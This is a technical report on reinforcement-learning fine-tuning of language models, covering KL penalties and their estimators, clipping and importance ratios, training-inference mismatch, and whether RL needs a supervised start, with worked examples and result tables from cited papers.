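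A response that the reference never gives has zero probability at the optimum, whatever its reward, because any other probability would make the KL infinite. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect. With a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response relative to an incorrect one by about 22,000. This can make a correct response common if the reference gives it once in a thousand tries, but not if the reference gives it once in a trillion. The policy would also have to sample the rare response at least once before training could reinforce it.

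The formula also gives the most reward that any method can gain for a given amount of drift. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the gain at the optimum is β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. In the example with β = 1, the KL is 0.297 in one direction and 0.268 in the other, so the average reward rises by 0.565.

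Real training runs can fall short of this limit. On a safety task and a summarising task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO earned substantially less reward than the optimum at the same KL. Sampling several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues had seen a similar gap with PPO, although longer training mostly closed it.

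### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for the optimal policy as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which gives the probability of each response before any evidence about preferences. The factor exp(r/β) represents that evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the example, strong evidence for the third response raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.34.

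The penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the best policy gives only the response with the highest reward, or chooses among those tied for highest. Korbak and colleagues call this loss of variety distribution collapse, and it can happen while the reward is still rising. They stress that neither a better reward nor fuller exploration would prevent it, because the objective without the penalty does not reward variety.

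Variety may be useful even when a question has one right answer, as a sum does. Korbak and colleagues concede that only the single best output matters for some tasks, but they point out that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, or sample several solutions and take the most common answer. But their argument needs a large enough β. At β = 0.25, the posterior in the example already puts 95% of the probability on one response.

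On this view, reinforcement learning is one way of approximating the posterior. Developers could also sample from the reference model until an acceptable output appears, or train the policy with a different divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite a method of the second kind that gets results comparable with penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that the penalty, not reward maximisation, explains the success of the standard recipe. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that other ways of reaching a similar target also work. Each still needs a reward or some other statement of what people prefer.

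The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it separates two kinds of failure. If the posterior itself favours bad responses, the fault lies in the reward, the reference or β, and better optimisation will only make the model worse. If the posterior is good but the model does not match it, the fault lies in the training. The reading is less useful for choosing β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes β as setting the size of the update, so that a strong penalty means a small update, but Bayes' rule does not determine how much weight a reward model's score should get.

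Korbak and colleagues also didn't explain why, in earlier experiments with human feedback, the reward had risen roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The exact formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives that relationship when rewards are normally distributed, though in practice they usually aren't.

### A penalty or a hard limit

A developer could cap drift instead of penalising it, by maximising the average reward subject to KL(π, π₀) ≤ ε. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that the two approaches are equivalent for an ideal optimiser, because each limit ε corresponds to some value of β. In the example, β = 1 gives the same policy as a limit of 0.30 nats, and β = 0.25 the same policy as a limit of 2.02 nats.

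The choice between a fixed β and a fixed limit matters in practice because developers don't know in advance which β corresponds to which limit. A fixed limit keeps the drift within bounds however large the rewards become, whereas under a fixed β the drift changes with the scale of the reward. Ziegler's controller is a compromise that adjusts the penalty until the KL is roughly at a target. Stopping training once the KL reaches a threshold is simpler, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes it as often giving much the same result as an explicit penalty.

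Both forms normally average the KL over prompts, so a low average can hide a large drift on a few prompts where the reward model is wrong.

The direction of the KL also affects the optimum. The usual direction, KL(π, π₀), suits a learned reward because it mainly discourages responses that are rare under the reference, where the reward is least reliable. Developers can also estimate it from the policy's own samples. For the opposite direction, KL(π₀, π), Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimum as

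π(y) = β × π₀(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses, β = 1 now gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, and β = 0.25 gives 0.07, 0.07 and 0.85. With the smaller β, the response that earns nothing keeps 7% of the probability instead of 0.2%. The same β thus asks for a different policy when the direction changes.

### Three ways to estimate the KL

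The exact KL over whole responses would need a sum over every possible response, so training software estimates it from samples. Three estimators are common. The machine-learning researcher John Schulman popularised them in a blog post, and practitioners call them k1, k2 and k3. If u is the sampled token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy, then

k1 = −log u, k2 = ½ (log u)², k3 = u − 1 − log u.

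In the three-token example from the start of the report, the policy's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reference's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true KL is 0.085.

| Sampled token | u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Second | 1.50 | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Third | 2.00 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Average under the policy | | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

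k1 is exactly right on average, but single values vary widely and can be negative, although a KL never is. k2 is slightly off on average. k3 is also exactly right on average, and its values vary much less in this setting, which explains its popularity. It becomes erratic when the policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference considers fairly likely. If the policy's probability is 0.001 and the reference's is 0.1, k3 is 94 and k1 is −4.6.

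### Wrong gradients from right estimates

Training needs the gradient of the KL, and a good estimate of a quantity does not automatically give a good estimate of its gradient. A change in the policy affects the KL in two ways. It changes the log ratio of each response, and it changes how often each response comes up. For an estimator k with the right average, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

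gradient of KL = average of [ ∇k + k × ∇ log π ].

Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, but each option produces only one of the two parts of the gradient. When the estimate is in the reward, the software treats it as a fixed number and the policy gradient supplies the second part. When it is in the loss, the software differentiates the formula and supplies the first part, but the second part is missing because the software cannot differentiate through the random draw of a token.

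For k1, the first part is zero on average. The gradient of k1 is ∇ log π, and its average under π is the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. So k1 gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, but in the loss it adds noise and no penalty.

When k3 is used in the loss, its average gradient is that of KL(π₀, π), the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This gradient trains the policy to imitate the reference's choice of next token at each point in the text. Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. The term u − 1 is in the formula only to reduce noise, and multiplying it by any constant leaves the average estimate unchanged. But the constant also scales the strength of the penalty, and setting it to zero removes the penalty.

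| Estimator | Gradient when placed in the reward | Gradient when placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct | Zero on average |
| k2 | Wrong | Correct for a single token |
| k3 | Wrong | That of the opposite KL, token by token |

When used as a loss, k2 gives the correct gradient for a single token, although its average is wrong. Over a whole response, this gradient is incomplete because it ignores how a token affects the divergence at later tokens. Correcting it requires multiplying the gradient of each token's log-probability by the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the response.

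These details matter because the wrong versions are in wide use. InstructGPT put k1 in the reward, which is correct. GRPO put k3 in the loss, and many later projects copied it. Tang and Munos trace related problems to popular open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct.

The harm from an incorrect KL gradient depends on how far the policy moves from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, putting the k3 estimator of KL in the loss gave similar rewards to the correct gradient at the same KL. The policy had stayed close to the reference, where the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a much larger KL. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

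Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found larger effects in ordinary training. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems at several penalty strengths. Using k1 in the loss made training unstable at some strengths, although in theory it should have had no effect. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every strength they tried. They use "reverse KL" for the KL of the policy from the reference, whereas Tang and Munos use it for the opposite direction.

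The other two versions were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. For the Qwen model, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions that were not part of the training. For the Llama model, it averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

To separate the effect of the gradient from that of the placement, Shah and colleagues put k3 in both the reward and the loss on the Qwen model. This supplies both parts of the gradient, so it should correct the error, and it did better than k3 in the loss alone. The result is good evidence that the gradient matters, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The same β does not impose an equally strong penalty in both directions, and scores in these experiments generally fell as β rose, so some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may come from a weaker effective penalty.

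None of the four versions is exactly correct when the samples come from an older policy. An importance ratio for the whole response would fix this, but it is extremely noisy for long responses. Implementations therefore usually apply a separate ratio to each token, and GRPO leaves these ratios out of its KL term.

Even with a correct gradient, it remains unclear whether to use a penalty at all. When Shah and colleagues trained a model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, it did best with no penalty. Their results also change how to interpret other comparisons of training with and without a penalty. If the penalised run had k1 in its loss, it had no working penalty, and if it used GRPO's version, it was pulled towards a different optimum from that of the stated objective.

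## The case for fewer constraints

Researchers who remove one or both limits argue that the dangers these limits guard against often do not arise in language-model training, or could be avoided by other means.

### A policy that starts out good

A network that learns an Atari game from scratch has to learn to interpret the screen as well as to play. Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *GPG* that a language model already has strong representations when reinforcement learning begins.

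The best-known evidence for this argument is now mainly of historical interest. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used learned rewards to train two models with about 7 billion parameters on summarisation and dialogue. They argued that a supervised model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, however large its vocabulary, so its gradients should be less noisy than those of a randomly initialised network and destructive updates should be rare.

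They tested this by removing parts of PPO. PPO's critic reduces noise in the advantages but introduces errors, and a setting called λ controls how much the advantages depend on it. The reward was highest when λ was set to remove the critic's predictions from the estimate of future reward, and it fell steadily as reliance on them grew. Clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and turning it off raised the reward slightly or left it unchanged.

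They then compared PPO with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm from 1992, which has no clipping or importance ratio. Their version treated each response as a single action and used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. A variant called RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1/3. These are the group-average advantages from the earlier example multiplied by 4/3.

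GPT-4 judged the results against responses from the datasets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient per token, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

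PPO and the simpler methods also estimate advantages differently, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the harm from clipping. The PPO baseline may also have been weak. With Llama, its dialogue responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the per-token policy gradient. The run with clipping turned off is more direct evidence, but it shows only that clipping had little effect when the policy was already changing slowly.

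Ahmadian and colleagues kept the reference penalty, which they considered crucial because optimising a reward model without it makes the text less coherent. Their method therefore relies on a good starting policy, slow changes and a penalty on drift. Responses in their reinforcement-learning runs with Llama averaged at most about 60 tokens, while recent reasoning runs allow 20,000 or more. The possible error from a given policy change grows with the length of the response, so a low clipping rate in 2024 is weak evidence about those longer runs.

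Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that REINFORCE with exact gradients can stall for a very long time on some problems, even though the starting model often gives the best response.

### Group policy gradient

Chu and colleagues removed both limits. Their method, group policy gradient (GPG), has no critic, importance ratio, clipping or reference model. For each token, the loss is

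−A × log π, with A = α × (reward − group average).

The factor α corrects for prompts on which every response is right or every response is wrong. These prompts contribute no gradient but still count in the batch average, which makes the update smaller. If half the batch consists of such prompts, α is 2. In their runs, α varied between 1.5 and 4. They also collected more samples whenever too little of the batch contributed a gradient.

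They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.9 |
| GRPO | 43.7 |
| GPG with GRPO's advantages | 45.3 |
| GPG without dividing by the group's standard deviation | 43.9 |
| The same, with α | 47.8 |
| The same, with at least 60% informative samples | 48.3 |

The fairest test of removing the limits is to compare the second row with the third, which shows a gain of 1.6 points. Most of that gain comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on one benchmark, the 2024 AIME competition. The larger gains came from α and the extra sampling, which GRPO could also use. The result supports the claim that GPG can work without the limits in this setting, but it is weak evidence that the limits hurt GRPO's performance.

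The gaps were wider on image tasks. GPG scored 76.2% against GRPO's 59.5% on a visual reasoning benchmark, and averaged 89.0% against 81.9% across four classification datasets.

Chu and colleagues also compared GPG with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the reference penalty. After 1,100 steps, GPG averaged 57.7 and DAPO 56.0. GPG used 45% as much training compute, 39% as much data, and 24 GB of memory instead of 28 GB. Little of this difference can come from dropping a reference model, since neither method needs one. DAPO keeps sampling until every prompt in the batch is informative, and GPG mostly avoids this extra sampling.

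The team also reports that adding a distribution constraint to GPG made it worse, but the table they cite compares ways of normalising the reward, so it doesn't support the claim.

Instead of the limits, GPG relies on fresh samples, small steps and large groups. The samples must be fresh because GPG has no ratio to correct for old ones. The learning rate in the DAPO comparison was one millionth. Larger groups help average out noise, and in a version without α, raising the group size from 2 to 16 increased the average score from 41.9 to 47.3. These conditions may not always be enough. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a GPG-style loss collapsed unless they added a sufficiently strong KL penalty.

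### Training only on fresh samples

If the software takes only one gradient step on each fresh batch, every importance ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect, so the step limit appears to serve no purpose.

In practice, the ratio is often not quite 1 even then, because the sampling and training programs can give different probabilities for the same weights. *IsoExec* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used text-generation program, traces this training–inference mismatch to rounding. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders, so their rounded results can differ. In one four-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2.

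Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how such differences can build up. Suppose the training software gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the sampling software gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and every response earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn from this reward. Each sampled A pushes the model's preference for A up by 0.5, and each sampled B pushes it down by 0.5. If the two programs agreed, the pushes would cancel. Here the average push is

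0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The model therefore becomes more likely to produce A simply because the sampler is. Marek and Ryabinin call this push "drift", using the word more narrowly than to mean distance from the reference model. After the update, the sampler receives the new weights and may again give A a higher probability than the trainer does, which would compound the error. Imitating a fixed model does not have this problem because the target does not change.

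Subtracting the group's average reward would remove the drift in this example, but not in general. A text that already contains most of a correct solution has a positive expected advantage, so the model still moves towards the sampler's choices from that point on, while after a mistake it moves away from them.

Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average push from each individual one. The push for A becomes 0.2 and the push for B becomes −0.8, so the average under the sampler is

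0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

The correction uses no importance ratio or clipping. An exact version would need the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, which would take up about 20 TB for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the trainer. This approximation worked as well as the exact version in their tests and added less than 1% to the running time.

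Score centering removes the drift, but it still measures which tokens earn reward under the sampler's probabilities. This limitation matters more when the sampler is many updates behind, and Marek and Ryabinin recommend adding importance weights in that case.

Another option is to remove the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes VeXact, a text generator that uses the same model code as the trainer and always adds numbers in the same order. With VeXact, REINFORCE trained stably without clipping, while an otherwise identical run with a standard generator deteriorated. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes another system in which the trainer and generator compute bit-for-bit identical probabilities.

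Exact agreement requires a fixed order of addition, which makes the software slower. Keeping responses fresh leaves expensive hardware idle, because the system has to wait for all of them, and in long coding tasks some take minutes while others take hours or days.

Using fresh samples also doesn't limit the size of the step, as Engstrom and colleagues noted about the first update on each batch. Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that fully on-policy GRPO collapsed in their tests, and they conclude that on-policy training needs a step limit that doesn't depend on the probability ratio.

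The mismatch may depend on the size of the updates. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a problem of optimisation as well as numerical precision, and proposes lowering the learning rate during training. In a fully on-policy run with a 4-billion-parameter model, the resulting smaller updates suppressed the mismatch near step 3,000. Such a learning-rate schedule does part of what the step limit does.

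### Limiting the weight instead of the gradient

Developers who reuse a batch for several updates cannot rely on fresh samples. CISPO offers them a compromise that keeps the importance ratio but handles large values differently. The company MiniMax introduced it in 2025 with its M1 model.

The motive was that PPO's clipping is biased against unlikely tokens. Words such as "However" and "Wait" can begin a useful change of direction in a chain of reasoning, but they are often unlikely at first, so clipping soon removes their gradients for the rest of the batch.

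For a token inside the clipping interval, PPO's gradient is r × A × ∇ log π. CISPO replaces r with a truncated weight:

min(r, c) × A × ∇ log π,

where c is a fixed cap. The software treats the weight as a constant and differentiates only log π. If it differentiated the capped ratio instead, the gradient would vanish above the cap, as it does in PPO when the advantage is positive.

Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.03, so its ratio is 3, and its advantage is positive. PPO with ε = 0.2 gives it no gradient, whereas CISPO with a cap of 2 gives it a weight of 2. The cap also helps when the advantage is negative. In the earlier example, where the ratio was 900, CISPO multiplies the gradient by only 2.

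The cap limits how much one token can contribute to an update, but not how far the policy moves. If a token has a ratio of 10 and a positive advantage, the update still pushes its probability up. CISPO therefore depends on the learning rate and on new samples arriving before the policy has moved too far.

Truncation also makes the correction inexact. In the example with tokens A and B, the full importance ratios are 0.625 and 2.5, and they cancel the drift exactly. With a cap of 2, the average push is

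0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.05,

so a sixth of the original drift returns. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) makes a related criticism of methods that shrink large ratios: they reduce noise, but they inevitably weaken the learning signal too.

### Rewards that a program can check

Dropping the reference penalty needs a different justification, because fresh samples don't correct a bad reward. The usual arguments come from work on two methods from 2025. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, pointed out that the penalty keeps the policy near text on which a reward model is accurate. An answer key recognizes a correct answer however unusual the reasoning before it, so they concluded that the penalty was unnecessary.

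Yu and colleagues, who proposed DAPO, argued that training with human feedback adjusts a model's behaviour while keeping it close to the starting model, but that a model learning long reasoning may have to write very differently. *Learning When to Think* (2026) adopts this argument and calls the penalty for moving away from the starting model counterproductive when training for long reasoning.

For a given KL per token, the total penalty grows with the length of the response. If a 10,000-token response has an expected KL of only 0.01 nats per token, the total is 100 nats. With β = 0.1, the InstructGPT objective would subtract 10 points on average, while a correct answer earns 1. Ziegler and colleagues worked with much shorter texts, so they could allow about 40 times as much KL per token.

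The penalty can also limit learning on hard problems. If the supervised start solves a problem once in a million tries, the best policy under the penalty with β = 0.1 solves it only 2% of the time. These calculations are arguments against a strong penalty. A β of 0.01 would hardly restrain the policy on such a problem, although it would still subtract a full point from the long response's reward.

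Dropping the reference model also saves memory and computation. PPO with a learned reward can require four models at once: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model. GRPO removes the critic, and a checker replaces the reward model, so dropping the reference leaves only the policy. At two bytes per parameter, the reference weights for a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB.

The software must also run every response through the reference model. Zhang, Kim and colleagues estimate that computing the probabilities of 128 responses of 32,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations for a model of this size. Their estimate is for recomputing the old policy's probabilities, but a reference model of the same size requires as many operations. Their method avoids one such pass per batch and reduced training time by about 18% on average.

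DAPO and Dr. GRPO each changed several things at once, so neither isolates the effect of the penalty. Dr. GRPO also stopped dividing each response's loss by its length, which had favoured long wrong answers, and stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Both methods kept a step limit, although DAPO raised its upper bound.

Later work has often omitted the penalty without retesting that choice. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) leaves the penalty out and cites recent practice, including DAPO. Zhang, Kim and colleagues also cite DAPO as their reason for omitting it from their main experiments, though they do test a version with it.

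Without the penalty, training depends on the checker being correct about whatever the policy produces. An answer key is nearly that reliable for problems with a single numerical answer, although it can reward a lucky guess. A test suite is less dependable, because a program that handles only the tested inputs earns full reward. The argument from verifiable rewards also does not address Korbak and colleagues' point that maximising reward reduces variety even when the reward is perfect.

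## Whether reinforcement learning needs a supervised start

Reinforcement learning strengthens responses the model has already produced, so a prompt adds nothing to the update when every sampled response fails. A supervised start can make the first successes frequent enough to learn from. Whether one is needed therefore depends on how often the pretrained model already succeeds.

### The chance of a useful group

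If a model solves a problem with probability p, all of 16 independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Success probability | All 16 fail | All 16 succeed | Group contributes to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 0% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 85.1% | 14.9% |

Raising the success probability from 0.001 to 0.1 makes about 50 times as many groups useful. Sampling more attempts can substitute for this, but it takes much more compute. At 0.001, a group of 64 attempts still contains no success 94% of the time, and an even chance of at least one success takes 693 attempts. These figures describe the signal at the start of training. The model may later get better at a hard problem by training on easier ones.

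A model with a higher average score can still produce less useful groups for GRPO. Suppose one model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. The first model scores higher, but GRPO can learn nothing from it because every group contains either 16 successes or 16 failures. The second model's groups almost always contain both successes and failures. For this reason, researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@16 is 60% for the first model and almost 100% for the second.

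### Response coverage

Response coverage is how readily a model produces a best response when sampled. If the probability of a best response is 0.001, finding one takes 1,000 tries on average. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, studied algorithms that can use the base model only by sampling from it. For a simplified class of language models, they proved that poor coverage need not increase the number of scored responses an algorithm requires, but it does set a minimum running time, since the algorithm may have to draw an enormous number of samples to find responses worth scoring.

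Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, examined how next-token training gives a model coverage in the first place. Their measure, the coverage profile, compares the model π with the source of its training responses, π_D:

Cov_N = probability, for a response y drawn from π_D, that π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N.

The profile is the share of the source's responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the source does, so lower is better. For example, if the source gives three solutions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0001, the ratios of source to model probability are 2, 3 and 1,000. At N = 16 the profile is 0.1, because only the third solution has a ratio of at least 16, and its probability under the source is 0.1.

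Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work. This method draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If Cov_N is at most ½, then 2N × ln(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the expected reward within Cov_N + ε of the source's. In the example, 96 samples bring it within 0.15.

Cross-entropy, the loss that supervised training minimises, is a poor guide to coverage. Suppose a source gives an unusual response once in 1,000 times, and none of the 500 training examples includes it. A model that fits the examples exactly gives that response a probability of zero. The KL of the source from the model is then infinite, although the model misses only 0.1% of what the source produces. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the KL kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse.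 The final KL also grew in proportion to response length, whereas coverage did not depend on length. They proved that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, which helps to explain why supervised training prepares a model for reinforcement learning.

These guarantees apply to best-of-N sampling. Chen and colleagues say the role of coverage in methods like GRPO is less well understood. Good coverage is probably not sufficient for those methods, since Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that plain policy-gradient training can stall even when coverage is good.

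### Warm starts before large language models

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato and colleagues (2015) trained networks to summarise text, translate it and caption images. A randomly initialised network choosing among thousands of words would almost never write a good sentence, so reinforcement learning would have only a sparse signal to learn from. They therefore trained the networks by imitation first, then applied REINFORCE to only the last few words of each sentence and gradually extended it towards the beginning.

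*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen et al., 2019) found that reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already likely. A correct word far down the model's ranking would have taken impractically long to reach the top. A constant reward, which carries no information about quality, improved translation about as much as a real one, so part of the benefit came from concentrating the model's probabilities.

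Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) released RL4LMs, a software library for training language models by reinforcement learning, and tested it on a range of writing tasks. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning usually beat either method alone. Their models, such as GPT-2 and T5, were small by current standards, so they had learned less in pretraining and had more to learn from the supervised stage.

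### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that a large enough pretrained model can skip the supervised stage. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer as the model began to check and revise its work. But the reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.

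To train DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long, readable solutions. It then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. This was followed by another supervised stage with about 800,000 examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's later article in *Nature* reports scores from intermediate stages of the training.

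| Model | AIME 2024 | Instruction following (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| After the small supervised set | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| After reinforcement learning from there | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 |

The fairest test of the small supervised set compares the first row with the third. The set made the model much better at following instructions and its reasoning easier to read, but it did not improve mathematics. The two rows also differ in the language reward, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced accuracy. The final model's small lead on AIME came only after the much larger supervised stage.

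R1-Zero started from a pretrained model that could already solve some problems. If its success rate were 15.6% on every problem, 93% of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one correct answer. The real share would be lower because some problems are much harder than others. DeepSeek also acknowledged that some web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The experiment shows that a separate supervised stage is unnecessary when the pretrained model already produces some correct answers.

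### Starting before pretraining is finished

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much pretraining is enough for reinforcement learning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical, and saved copies during training. They then trained each copy in three separate ways, with GRPO alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO.

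After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it matched the two-stage recipe even though it used no worked solutions. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 billion tokens of pretraining for a model of this size.

Direct training was less reliable on the earliest copies, those taken between 4 and 10 billion tokens. Some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and Bansal and colleagues left those runs out of the reported figures. Direct training can therefore reach 18% from such an early copy, but a developer should not expect that from a single run. Such failures are unsurprising if a run's progress depends on a few lucky early successes.

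The result also depended on how many worked solutions the supervised stage used. The main comparison used one solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all available solutions, about 23 per problem, the two-stage recipe had the best single-attempt accuracy, and supervised training alone had the best pass@8 and pass@32.

Direct reinforcement learning compared less favorably with supervised training on the harder MATH problems. A 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the small model but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining worked better than increasing model size, and direct reinforcement learning then matched the supervised baseline. The model had evidently learned from examples in the pretraining data some of what a supervised stage would have taught it.

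Bansal and colleagues also argue that supervision limits exploration. In the two-stage recipe, supervised training raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32. But the two recipes ended with similar pass@32 on GSM8K. Supervised training had already raised pass@32, which left reinforcement learning less to add, so the opposite changes during reinforcement learning are weak evidence that supervision reduced what the model could eventually do.

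### How imitation can narrow a model

Supervised training can reduce coverage when it keeps raising the probability of responses that the model already gives often. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over eight methods of solving a problem, only one of which is right. Its pass@16 is 88%. If training on other problems leads it to choose one wrong method 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% evenly over the other seven, its pass@16 falls to 2%.

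Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, tried to prevent this by dropping examples that the model had already learned. Their method records the loss on each demonstration before training, then skips a set fraction of every batch, choosing the demonstrations whose loss has fallen the most. The remaining updates go to responses that are still too rare.

Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model on mathematics or code. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The largest gain was on a test of predicting what short programs output, where pass@16 rose from 24% to 41%. They then ran the same GRPO procedure from both kinds of supervised model. The table gives single-attempt accuracy.

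| Supervised data and test | Standard, before RL | TailSFT, before RL | Standard, after RL | TailSFT, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, MBPP+ | 53.0 | 51.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 |
| Magicoder, MBPP+ | 55.4 | 54.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, MBPP+ | 58.3 | 55.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, hardest MATH problems | 24.8 | 25.2 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2, AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 15.6 |

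In all three coding comparisons, the model that scored lower before reinforcement learning scored higher after it. This is good evidence against choosing a starting model by its single-attempt accuracy. Since GRPO used only four responses per prompt, coverage may have mattered more here than it would with larger groups.

*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the influence of tokens that are unlikely under the pretrained model. One version, PriFT-prob, multiplies each token's loss by its probability under a frozen copy of that model. The other, PriFT-mass, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that are no more likely than the target and trains on the target only if the total is at least 0.5. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their totals are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, so training skips the third token when it is the target.

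They compared both with standard fine-tuning and with DFT, an earlier method that weights each token by the probability the model being trained assigns to it. Under DFT, a token that becomes more likely gets a larger weight, which makes it more likely still. The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Starting model | Accuracy before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Accuracy after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
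|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 29.9 | 66.4 | – | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 23.2 | 55.0 | 42.7 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 57.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 63.8 | 46.2 | 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 65.6 | 47.7 | 67.6 |

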